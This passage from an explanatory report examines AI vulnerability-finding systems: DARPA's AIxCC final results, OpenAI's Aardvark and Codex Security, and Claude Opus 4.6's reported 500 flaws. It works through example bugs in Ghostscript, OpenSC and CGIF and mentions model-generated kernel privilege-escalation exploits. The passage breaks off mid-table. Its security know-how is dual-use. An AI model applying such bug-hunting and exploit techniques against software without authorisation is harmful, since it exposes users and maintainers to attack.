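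Theori, which came third, relied much more on its models. Theori (2025) says that its system, RoboDuck, was the only one that could find and prove a bug without fuzzing or related techniques. It started with a long list of possible bugs, some from a static analyser and some from models reading the code. A model then estimated how likely each one was to be real, and agents investigated the most promising. The agents first looked for an input that reached the suspicious code, then for one that made it fail. RoboDuck also ran ordinary fuzzers alongside the agents. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, which compares the teams based on interviews, RoboDuck gave those fuzzers the agents' failed attempts as starting inputs.

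Team Atlanta combined as many independent methods as it could in its system, Atlantis. It had models write input generators and custom mutators for its fuzzers, and it put a lot of work into traditional techniques such as concolic execution, which tracks the conditions a program checks as it runs and solves them to find inputs that take a different path. Eight different agents wrote patches. One patching component used a version of the open model Llama that the team had trained further.

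These are the results and spending of all seven teams, based on figures from Zhang and colleagues. Accepted proofs and patches can be for real flaws as well as planted ones.

| Team | Score | Accepted proofs | Accepted patches | Patch accuracy | Computing | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 84% | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 79% | $18,500 | $21,100 |
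| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 32% | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 23% | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 100% | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 75% | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 33% | $7,100 | $600 |

A team's spending on models is a poor indicator of how much its system relied on them. Trail of Bits built a fuzzing-based system but spent more than half of its money on models, while Theori spent only about a third. 42-b3yond-6ug relied on traditional fuzzing and gave models only minor jobs, such as writing starting inputs, yet it had nearly as many accepted proofs as Team Atlanta. It finished sixth largely because of a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches.

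Theori had more accepted proofs and patches than Trail of Bits but also far more wrong submissions. It lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Theori allowed RoboDuck to submit some patches without a proof, but Zhang and colleagues found that its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect that RoboDuck was generating patches in parallel without properly removing duplicates.

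### What the models added

Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the contest logs which technique had found which flaw, because the systems mixed many methods and the teams had uploaded only some of their records. After the contest, they therefore tested simpler tools on the same 63 flaws. They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer for up to six hours, with 16 processor cores per harness, and repeated this three times. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, for a total of 34.

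The competing systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzer had missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Some of these needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF file with an embedded form. Others were behind a check that random changes are very unlikely to satisfy, such as a required text pattern or data that must decompress correctly. A language model can read the check in the code and write an input that passes it. Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of the 22. Their best evidence is FuzzingBrain, which used only ordinary fuzzing and language models and found several flaws that the fuzzer alone had missed.

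Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system was given the lines that had changed, so the models mainly had to work out how to trigger a flaw in a small piece of suspicious code. This is closer to Big Sleep's search of recent SQLite changes than to an open-ended search of a large project.

The fuzzer's score of 34 also somewhat overstates its ability. Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, while the contestants had to divide their effort among as many as 55 harnesses in a project. The organisers had deliberately made many of the later C flaws easy for a fuzzer to find, because they wanted those challenges to test patching and removing duplicates.

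For patching, the comparison used two simple agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and the other was a basic patching agent from Team Atlanta. Both received a working proof for every flaw, which the contestants had to find themselves. Claude Code correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws and the other agent 31, for about $340 in model fees in total. The contestants' systems patched 16 flaws that neither agent could.

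The simple agents also produced many patches that passed the automatic checks but were wrong. Two human reviewers read every patch that had passed, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. Others changed what the program did in ways that its tests didn't cover. One, for example, made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges. The contest also relied on automatic tests to accept patches, although it had more proofs to test them with, so some of the patches it accepted might fail a careful review.

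Much of the difference in scores came from systems that stopped working. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped producing results after the third and fourth of the contest's seven phases, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Atlantis also missed every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Office files. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only the simple techniques, but applied them reliably, would have finished in the top three. Team Atlanta has an interest in stressing reliability because that is where it won, but the logs support its claim that reliability mattered.

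### Why DARPA published two sets of percentages

The systems in the final found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA has published two different percentages for each of these numbers, because it changed its count of how many flaws it had planted:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, as first announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
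| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The figure of 70 comes from the award ceremony, where Carney presented the results in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the same figure. According to an editor's note now on that article, the competition's administrator reviewed the count and arrived at 63. The note doesn't explain what was wrong with the other seven. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* carries the same correction. DARPA's September 2025 podcast still used 70, which is one reason the old percentages continue to circulate. The corrected percentages are the better choice because Zhang and colleagues also list 63 flaws.

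DARPA's corrected page introduces another error by describing 68% as the share of "the vulnerabilities identified" that the teams patched. The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws but 80% of the 54 they found. In the semifinal, they had patched 15 of the 22 they found, also 68%.

Part of the rise from 37% to 86% in a year was real improvement. The teams had newer models and another year to work on their systems, and average patching time fell from two hours to 45 minutes. But the test also changed. DARPA (2024) lists the semifinal's five targets as Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika, so most of the software was different in the final. In 2024 the systems had to run in a tightly restricted environment and could submit patches only for flaws they had found themselves. In 2025 the teams ran their own clouds, and a patch could score if it stopped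 any team's proof of a vulnerability.

The final's flaws may also have been easier to find. The ordinary fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues tested, under good conditions, found 54% of them, a larger share than all the semifinal systems combined found of theirs. So the two percentages can't be used to calculate how quickly the technology improved.

The 86% is also a combined result for seven systems. Team Atlanta had the most accepted proofs, with 43, so its system found at most 68% of the planted flaws. Anyone who downloads a single system can expect it to find less than 86%, even on this kind of test.

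### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws

The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal, Team Atlanta's system found the only one, in SQLite. On the day of the final results, DARPA reported 18, 6 in C and 12 in Java. One of the six was in systemd, a core part of most Linux systems, whose maintainers had found and fixed it independently. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the 18, all in Java. The systems had written three of those patches without a proof.

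The count later grew. Zhang and colleagues list 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports a final count of 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the disclosures. The security company Ada Logics reproduced all 27 flaws for the fund before anyone contacted the maintainers.

Woeste acknowledges that a reproducible issue is not necessarily a vulnerability. Some of the 27 had disappeared by the time Ada Logics checked them, because the projects had changed their code. She thinks some teams gave the projects their fuzzing harnesses too early, so the projects' own fuzzing found the same bugs first. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the issues. Others did not count as security problems under the project's own rules. For example, Apache POI's developers tell users to expect any type of exception when they process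 a document, so an input that causes one is not a vulnerability. Woeste does not say how many of the 27 remained.

Judging by the list of 25, most of the flaws were fairly minor. More than half were in PDFBox and POI, and most of the Java flaws made the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker could use such a flaw to knock out a server, but not to take control of it. The ten C flaws include four integer overflows, a memory leak and only two buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. But the contestants had only a few days, and finding real flaws was not their main task.

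### What $152 bought

The seven teams spent about $359,000 on the final, well under half of what they had available. This included $82,000 on language models. DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

Comparing the $152 with a bug bounty is misleading. A company pays a bounty for a real flaw that it did not know about, but Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost of one successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle. A system that proved a planted flaw, patched it and bundled the two therefore succeeded three times. A correct verdict on somebody else's report also counted as a success.

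The $152 figure is hard to reproduce, even as an average for the contest. At $152 per success, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes. According to the accuracy figures from Zhang and colleagues, the teams made only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, which would put the average above $800. DARPA's count may include duplicate proofs, of which Lacrosse's system alone produced more than a thousand.

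Dividing the whole bill by the 18 real flaws gives about $20,000 each. This is not a good estimate of the cost of finding a zero-day either, because the money also paid for finding and patching the planted flaws, and because several teams could find the same real flaw. It also leaves out most of the labour costs. DARPA had given the finalists $14 million in semifinal prizes, the organisers had prepared the targets, and Ada Logics had to check the results. A usable estimate would require running the systems on ordinary software and recording the failed searches and the time people spent checking results.

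### The released systems since August 2025

To collect their prizes, the teams had to publish their systems as open-source software. The systems were not easy to use outside the contest, because most teams had written theirs for a large cloud installation and a scoring program. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had to adapt them to accept more kinds of input and write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits also released a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop. Team Atlanta's laboratory at Georgia Tech built a platform that runs several teams' systems on local machines. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes how the platform puts each system in a separate container, with its own limits on computing and model spending, and passes inputs, proofs and patches between the systems. The Open Source Security Foundation took over hosting the platform in April 2026, according to Diecks (2026)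 in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. When that programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and Redis, and had earned $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw, a better guide than the $152 to what DARPA thought a real finding was worth, although it is a prize and not a cost.

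FuzzingBrain's campaign is the best documented. By February 2026, the team had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The team rated 22 of them high or critical. They include a buffer overflow in the directory server OpenLDAP and another in simdutf, a text-conversion library that the JavaScript platform Node.js depends on.

The team's method had changed since the contest. In the final, according to Trail of Bits' interviews, about 90% of FuzzingBrain's proofs came directly from a model's reasoning, and fuzzing was a fallback. In the later campaign, the model mainly wrote new harnesses. The team then ran ordinary fuzzers on them, typically for more than 20 hours per target, and checked each crash for signs that the harness had misused the code. The change makes sense because the contest had supplied harnesses, while real projects often have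 too few, as GStreamer did.

FuzzingBrain says that fewer than 5% of its findings were false positives, but that figure depends on a generous definition of a vulnerability. Two of the six findings it lists for the printing system CUPS are in the functions `fuzz_array` and `fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts`. Judging by their names, these functions belong to the project's test code, which attackers normally cannot reach. Five more of the 62 findings are memory leaks. The 43 confirmations are stronger evidence because they came from the maintainers.

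Other finalists have reported similar numbers. Woeste credits Team Atlanta with 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, nine of them fixed at the time of her post. She credits 42-b3yond-6ug with 12 in or around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software. DARPA's total of 83 probably includes some of these, so the counts can't be added.

Theori now sells a successor to RoboDuck called Xint, which has found flaws in the databases Redis, PostgreSQL and MariaDB. Trail of Bits, whose contest system, Buttercup, had relied mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and versions of GPT-4.1, began working with OpenAI in 2026. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports hundreds of bugs from the first week of that project. The company's engineers and open-source maintainers used newer models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that week they proposed 64 code changes and opened 51 public issues across 19 projects.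 These results depended on dozens of people and much stronger models, so they are not evidence of what Buttercup can do by itself.

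## OpenAI's Aardvark, October 2025, and its successor Codex Security

All seven finalists in DARPA's contest combined language models with fuzzers. In October 2025, less than three months after the results, OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* announced a security agent that did not rely on fuzzing. The agent, powered by GPT-5, looked for flaws roughly as a person would, by reading code, running tests and using tools. It had already been running for several months on OpenAI's own code and that of outside partners. Aardvark was a product that mainly monitored customers' code as programmers changed it. Most of the numbers OpenAI later published therefore come from customers' code, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

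### From threat model to patch

In its first stage, Aardvark reads the whole repository, meaning the project's code and its recorded history, and writes a threat model, which describes the software's design and what it needs to protect. In the earlier example of the web shop that shows invoice 1042 to anyone who types in its number, the threat model might include a rule that the code never states, that customers may see only their own invoices.

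In the second stage, scanning, Aardvark checks each new commit against the threat model and the rest of the code. Suppose a commit adds a page that lets users download invoices as PDFs without checking who they are. Aardvark would flag the change, annotate the code and explain step by step what could go wrong.

It then tries to trigger the suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a test can do no damage. In this example, it could log in as one customer and request another's invoice. OpenAI says this helps keep false positives low. For a logic flaw, though, the test is reliable only if the threat model is accurate. If the shop publishes some invoices on purpose, the agent could download one and wrongly call it a vulnerability. OpenAI later let users edit the threat model.

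Finally, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes a patch. Aardvark scans the patch and attaches it to the finding. A person then reviews the patch and decides whether to accept it.

### Watching commits and searching finished code

An agent reviewing a commit only has to check whether a small amount of new code broke anything. DARPA's delta scans worked similarly, as did Big Sleep's search of recent SQLite changes. Scanning commits continuously lets developers fix a flaw before many people run the faulty code. OpenAI researchers later reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Chrome's developers fixed three of them within days of their introduction.

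Scanning new commits won't find a flaw that has been in a file since 2005, so Aardvark also scans a repository's history when a customer first connects it. Searching old code is harder, since there may be decades of it and no recent change to indicate where to look.

The two kinds of search also leave different public records. A flaw fixed before release usually gets no CVE identifier, because ordinary users never had the faulty version. Watching commits could therefore prevent a lot of harm while adding little to public counts. Aardvark's open-source results seem to come mainly from searching existing code. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) attributes them to "reasoning over entire codebases".

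### The 92% test

OpenAI gave one recall figure for Aardvark, which identified 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of "golden" repositories. OpenAI published very little about how it arrived at this figure.

The first missing detail is the number of flaws in the test. A score of 92% could mean finding 23 of 25 flaws or 460 of 500. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 98% with 25 flaws, and from about 89% to 94% with 500.

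OpenAI also didn't report false positives, so Aardvark's recall figure doesn't show how many of its reports were correct. If Aardvark found 92 of 100 flaws and raised 10 false alarms, about 90% of its reports would be correct, but with 100 false alarms, fewer than half would be.

GPT-5 may also have seen some of the known flaws in training, since such flaws are often public, along with their fixes and sometimes a detailed explanation. OpenAI did not say whether it had checked. Newly planted flaws avoid that problem, but they may be unusually easy to find, as Stenberg thought the ones in curl were. OpenAI combined the two kinds, so readers can't tell how Aardvark did on either. If half the flaws were known and half were planted, 92% could mean that Aardvark found every known flaw and 84% of the planted ones.

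It is also unclear whether Aardvark had to trigger a flaw or only point it out to get credit, and how many attempts it had. Both can greatly affect scores, and extra attempts alone raised Naptime's considerably.

For these reasons, the 92% doesn't show that Aardvark was better than the systems in DARPA's contest, which together found 86% of the planted flaws. Those systems worked under a time limit on flaws that no model had seen, and mostly had to produce an input that triggered each one. The 92% is reasonable evidence that Aardvark could spot many flaws in repositories chosen because they contained flaws, but it gives little indication of how much Aardvark would miss in ordinary software.

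### Ten identifiers and CodeMender's 72 fixes

OpenAI said that it had reported "numerous" flaws that Aardvark found in open-source projects, and that ten of them had received CVE identifiers. Ten is the smallest of the four headline numbers, but it counts flaws at the latest stage of the disclosure process. Google's 20 were reported flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A CVE identifier normally means that a maintainer or another body in the CVE programme has accepted the flaw, but not that the flaw is serious. OpenAI did not say how many candidates Aardvark had raised or how many reports the company had sent, so the ten could be most of Aardvark's real findings or a small part of them.

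Google DeepMind announced its CodeMender agent in the same month and said that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. That number can't be compared directly with the number of flaws Aardvark found, because a fix may repair a flaw that a fuzzer or a person found earlier, and fixes don't always correspond to flaws one to one.

Some fixes don't correspond to any particular flaw. For example, CodeMender added annotations to parts of the image library libwebp so that the compiler would insert bounds checks. In the `greet` function, such a check would stop the 40-letter name from overflowing the buffer, even if nobody had noticed the missing length check. Such a fix may be more useful than another bug report, but it doesn't add to the count of flaws found. However, a maintainer's acceptance of a fix is a stage that most findings never reach.

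### Codex Security's 11,353 findings

In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the product Codex Security, built it into Codex and opened it to many more paying customers. OpenAI reported that over the previous 30 days the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside beta testers' repositories and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings.

That makes 11,353 findings in total, or about one for every 106 commits. Critical findings came to about one for every 1,500 commits. The product also scans old commits when a customer connects a repository, so these rates don't measure how often programmers introduced serious flaws that month.

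The total is surprisingly high given the bug rate OpenAI had reported earlier. When it launched Aardvark, the company said its testing showed that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. At that rate, 1.2 million commits would include about 14,400 that introduced bugs of any kind, many of them presumably minor or irrelevant to security. Codex Security's high-severity and critical findings alone came to nearly 80% of that number. Perhaps the testers' code was unusually risky, or the 1.2% covered only a narrow class of bug. Many of the findings may also have been wrong, duplicated or overrated. OpenAI published nothing that would show which of these explanations is right.

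OpenAI counted the 11,353 findings at an early stage, so they are candidate vulnerabilities. Codex Security tests findings in a sandbox "where possible", but OpenAI did not say how many the product had reproduced, or how many customers had agreed with or fixed. The severity ratings apparently came from the product itself.

OpenAI reported that during the beta, false positive rates fell by more than 50% across all repositories, and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. In one repository, "noise" fell by 84%. But these are relative changes without starting rates. A drop in the false positive rate from 80% to 39% would fit the claim, and so would a drop from 10% to 4%. In the first case, about 4,400 of the 11,353 findings would be false, and in the second, about 450. The large drop in exaggerated ratings also suggests that early versions exaggerated often.

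The Hacker News (2026) reported that the 11,353 findings included flaws in open-source projects such as OpenSSH and PHP, but OpenAI's announcement describes the two separately. The 11,353 findings came from beta customers' repositories, and the open-source flaws came from OpenAI's own scans of software it relies on. Comparing 11,353 with Anthropic's 500 therefore probably sets unconfirmed candidates in mostly private code against validated flaws in public code.

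For open source, OpenAI said that maintainers and others had assigned 14 CVEs, "with dual reporting on two". Its list of examples has 16:

| Software | CVEs | Types of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Thorium, a malware-analysis platform from CISA | 7 | Writing files outside the intended folder, injected directory queries, disabled certificate checks and others |
| GnuTLS, an encryption library | 3 | Memory errors |
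| GnuPG, an encryption program | 2 | Stack buffer overflows |
| Gogs, a server for hosting code | 2 | Bypasses of login checks |
| OpenSSL | 2 | Buffer overflow; overflow with a bypass of an integrity check |

The mismatch between 14 and 16 probably comes from the two flaws that someone else also reported. The seven in Thorium and three in GnuTLS total ten, so they may be the ten from October 2025, which OpenAI did not list at the time. If so, the public count grew by only four to six in about four months, while the product produced thousands of findings a month for customers.

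The list is also good evidence that Aardvark could find flaws that don't cause crashes. One flaw in Thorium, for example, is that changing a password does not end existing sessions, so an attacker who is already logged in stays logged in. However, seven of the 16 entries come from a single project, so the list is weaker evidence of how Aardvark performs across open-source software than its length suggests.

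In June 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that the product had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. A chart on the same page shows only "500K+ Fixed findings". The 70,000 is the better number because someone looked at each finding. OpenAI does not explain how the automatic check works, and a finding could disappear because programmers deleted or rewrote the code for other reasons. Neither total is broken down by severity, so they can't be compared directly with the 11,353 either.

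### OpenAI's later work on open-source software

OpenAI's largest open-source effort relies much more on people than Aardvark did. Under Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026, OpenAI pays security researchers, mainly from Trail of Bits, to work with maintainers and gives them its strongest models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models still produce many false positives. Engineers therefore reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's threat model, remove duplicates and correct the severity before a maintainer sees it.

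The researchers also returned to fuzzing, using GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to build a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that this would normally take several weeks. Another system does variant analysis, which means it extracts the pattern behind each old CVE and searches other code for the same mistake. Two automatic judges try to reject each result as a false positive before an engineer confirms it. Trail of Bits found the newer models especially good at variant analysis.

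By November 2026, Trail of Bits had counted 2,055 reported issues in 72 codebases. Its engineers had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged 472. The total covers reports of potential bugs, including those closed during triage, when reports are sorted into real and false. Some of the entries look very similar. For Scapy, a tool for inspecting network traffic, Trail of Bits lists a high-severity report that partial TLS record headers halt a capture and a medium-severity report that a partial TLS record header closes one. These may be different flaws, but it is hard to tell from the titles. The count of merged patches is more reliable, although a patch can fix an ordinary bug as well as a vulnerability.

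OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the home page of the wider programme, gives much lower figures of 858 issues in 41 codebases and 143 accepted patches. OpenAI does not explain the difference, and the page may show an older count.

OpenAI's own researchers reported more clearly what stage some findings had reached. GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of possible flaws in the Linux kernel. For some of these, it automatically produced 24 exploits that give an ordinary user higher privileges and 8 proofs of concept that leak kernel addresses. In FreeBSD, another operating system, researchers confirmed 34 vulnerabilities and produced 7 exploits that raise a user's privileges. A working exploit is stronger evidence than a crash because it also shows that an attacker could use the flaw. These results came from research campaigns with newer models, so they don't show what Codex Security finds by itself.

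### Disclosure without deadlines

OpenAI had adopted rules for reporting flaws in other people's software before it announced Aardvark. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review every report from an automated system. OpenAI then contacts the maintainer privately and normally waits for consent before publishing anything. It sets no fixed deadline, whereas Google usually allows 90 days.

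OpenAI reasons in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models will find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to fix properly. It keeps the right to publish without consent if attackers are already using a flaw, if the maintainer doesn't respond or act, or if it decides that disclosure is in the public interest. The last exception is broad enough to leave much of the timing to OpenAI's judgement.

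Having no fixed disclosure deadline would have removed one of the FFmpeg volunteers' complaints about Google, the public countdown, though they would still have had to fix the flaws. But it also means that a slow project can leave its users unknowingly exposed for a long time. OpenAI's claims are also harder to check, because the "numerous" flaws of October 2025 could stay private indefinitely, whereas with a 90-day deadline outsiders know roughly when they will be able to inspect a finding.

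Two critical flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, put private coordination under much more pressure in 2026. They could let an attacker run code on a website's server. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif discovered them in August through Patch the Planet. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready on 21 October, because current models can quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack. The secrecy broke down shortly before that date, and many sites went offline as a precaution.

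The wait was about two months, so a 90-day deadline would not have forced earlier publication. But OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of 21 October says that another security company, Wiz, had found both flaws independently. If two groups of defenders found the same flaws at around the same time, attackers might have found them too, and each extra week of secrecy would have given those attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

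## Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026: how the 500 flaws were found and what outsiders could confirm

On 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found more than 500 high-severity flaws. They work with Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests what the company's models could do if misused. They gave the model no custom scaffold and no instructions on method, leaving it to make most of the decisions that OpenAI fixed in advance for Aardvark, which follows a set order of threat model, scan, sandbox test and patch. They described three of the flaws, and for the next two months outsiders had little else to judge the claim by.

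### What the researchers gave Claude

Claude worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with access to the latest versions of open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues gave it standard utilities such as Python, along with the debuggers and fuzzers that human researchers use, and let it work out how to use them. Naptime had similar tools in 2024, but Glazunov and Brand had built them specially for a language model.

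A result obtained this way reveals more about the model, because no elaborate scaffold contributed to it. A simple setup is also easy for others to copy. In March 2026 Carlini told a security conference that he had used Claude Code to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, one of them 23 years old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him as saying that he had never found a flaw of this kind before.

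Early coverage gave some readers the wrong idea of how independent Claude had been. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, the first press report, said the model had found the flaws "with little to no prompting". In the Hacker News discussion *Opus 4.6 uncovers 500 zero-day flaws in open-source code* (2026), one participant took this to mean that nobody had asked Claude to look for flaws, and wondered whether Anthropic was happy to let it set its own agenda.

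Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, clarified this the next day. He said that researchers gave the model the goal of finding security flaws in selected software, and that it chose its own methods (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*). So people set the goal and picked the targets. Someone also had to prepare the virtual machines and collect the results, although Carlini and colleagues do not describe that work. Claude worked autonomously between receiving a project and producing a crash.

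### From a crash to a validated flaw

The checking had three stages. In the first, Carlini and colleagues monitored the programs for crashes and ran sanitizers to catch memory errors that don't cause crashes. This stage doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

A crash may be harmless, and fifty crashing inputs may all have the same cause. In the second stage, Claude therefore critiqued its own findings, removed duplicates and reprioritised the rest. This probably reduced the work for the people who handled the findings next, but it isn't an independent check, because a model that overestimates a flaw at first may well do so again.

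People took over in the third stage. Anthropic's security researchers validated each flaw in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help with both tasks. Axios reported that either a member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated each of the 500 flaws. If each validation took half a day, all 500 would take one person about a working year.

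It isn't clear what this validation involved. A reviewer can rerun the crashing input to confirm that it works, which takes minutes, or work out what an attacker could do with the flaw, which may take days. Rerunning the inputs would support the claim that Claude found 500 real memory errors, but the claim that all of them were high-severity would need the longer check. Carlini and colleagues say they designed the process to reduce false positives, so they may also have discarded some real flaws that were hard to confirm.

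### Ghostscript and the incomplete fix

Ghostscript processes PostScript and PDF files, and many other programs use it to print or preview documents. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but neither produced anything significant. It then looked through the project's commit history and found an earlier change that fixed a security problem.

Cyber Security News supplies some detail. The earlier change concerned a bounds check in the code that handles fonts. Claude looked for other places that called the same function and found one, in a file named `gdevpsfx.c`, that lacked the check. This invented example has the same structure:

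```c
/* first caller, after the earlier fix */
if (n <= held)
    combine(values, held, n);

/* second caller, in another file, never fixed */
combine(values, held, n);
```

Suppose `combine` takes the last `n` numbers from an array of `held` numbers. If `held` is three and a malformed font sets `n` to five, the function reaches two places before the start of the array. Only the first caller now rejects such a value. SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026) describes the Ghostscript flaw as a stack buffer underflow, which means the program goes past the beginning of a buffer. Claude quickly wrote a file that crashes Ghostscript, which confirmed the flaw.

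Big Sleep had also found its first SQLite flaw by working from past commits, but Google's researchers had collected the commits and prompted the agent to look for related problems. Claude turned to the commit history on its own, after two other methods had failed. Of the three published cases, this one best supports Graham's statement that the model chose its methods.

Searching for repeats of a known bug is an old method, as the computer scientist David Chisnall pointed out on Mastodon in reply to the security journalist Dan Goodin's post *I'm curious to know what people think about Anthropic's claim*. The operating system OpenBSD has a policy that anyone who finds a security bug should look for similar ones and fix them all. A tool called Coccinelle can search a whole project for code that matches a known mistake. Chisnall said that few projects use it, and that having a person do the same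 work is so expensive that almost nobody does. He thought this was a good use for a language model. The main change is then that the search is cheaper, which matters because programmers who make a mistake in one place tend to repeat it, so there should be many half-finished fixes like the one in Ghostscript.

### OpenSC and the disputed overflow

Claude again tried fuzzing and reading the code without success on OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. It then searched the project for calls to functions that often cause vulnerabilities, and found several consecutive calls to `strcat`, which adds one string to the end of another without checking whether the result fits.

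Such code is dangerous if the joined strings can be longer than the buffer, which held 4,096 bytes according to Cyber Security News. If a program joins three strings of up to 2,000 letters each, the result can reach 6,000 and overflow the buffer. If earlier code limits each string to 1,000 letters, the total never exceeds 3,000, and the code is bad style but harmless.

Carlini and colleagues write that Claude identified a buffer overflow here. They mention a crashing input for each of the other two flaws but not for this one. They found that existing fuzzers had seldom run the line because so many conditions had to hold first, and they offer this as an example of Claude directing its effort better than a fuzzer. Because fuzzers had hardly tested the line, the flaw had not really survived years of fuzzing.

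Several outsiders doubted that it was a vulnerability. A Mastodon user called reverseics analyzed what appears to be this case and concluded that the code did use unsafe functions but that, as far as they could tell, an attacker could not exploit them. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog found it unclear from the published code how anyone could exploit it.

OpenSC's developers changed the code in pull request 3554 (a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code). Schwartz (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Gentoo, quoted the request's explanation on a security mailing list in *Re*: "The strcat is a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs." The developer who wrote the request proposed replacing `strcat` with `strlcat`, which takes the size of the buffer and cuts off whatever doesn't fit, and put the word "safe" in quotation marks. Schwartz thought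 the maintainers saw the change as pointless and made it only because they were fed up with security reports.

That is Schwartz's guess at their motives. The wording would also fit a developer who prefers code that nobody has to argue about. The developers did not say they were fixing a vulnerability, so their patch is weak evidence that one existed. Anthropic still counted the patch among its early successes.

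Even a confirmed overflow in OpenSC may not be severe. OSV's *CVE-2025-66215* (2026) describes a different one, a write past the end of a buffer, and rates it 3.8 out of 10, or low. The attacker needs physical access to the computer while somebody is using a smart card or similar token. Carlini and colleagues do not say what access an attacker would need to exploit the `strcat` flaw. If it required the same access, calling it high-severity would be hard to justify.

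### CGIF and the missing clear codes

The third flaw, the most convincing of the three, is in CGIF, a library that creates GIF images. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which replaces runs of pixels with codes.

The encoder keeps a table of runs it has already seen, which starts with only the individual colours. At each step, the encoder takes the longest run of upcoming pixels that is already in the table, writes the code for it, and adds that run plus the next pixel to the table as a new entry. Once the table is full, the encoder writes a special "clear" code, removes everything but the colours from the table, and starts filling it again.

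CGIF had to set aside memory for the codes before it knew how many there would be. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026), a later record of the finding, explains that CGIF's calculation left out the clear codes that the encoder writes whenever the table fills up. The calculation allowed for one clear code at the start, one code for every pixel and one code to mark the end. That would have been enough if the table never filled up, because each code for the image data stands for at least one pixel.

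A toy version shows the effect. Take an image of eight pixels in three colours, A A B B C C A C, and a table with room for only three new entries. The formula reserves 1 + 8 + 1 = 10 places. The encoder then writes these codes:

| Place | Code written | Entry added to the table | Room left in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | none | 3 |
| 2 | A | AA | 2 |
| 3 | A | AB | 1 |
| 4 | B | BB | 0 |
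| 5 | clear | none | 3 |
| 6 | B | BC | 2 |
| 7 | C | CC | 1 |
| 8 | C | CA | 0 |
| 9 | clear | none | 3 |
| 10 | A | AC | 2 |
| 11 | C | none | 2 |
| 12 | end | none | 2 |

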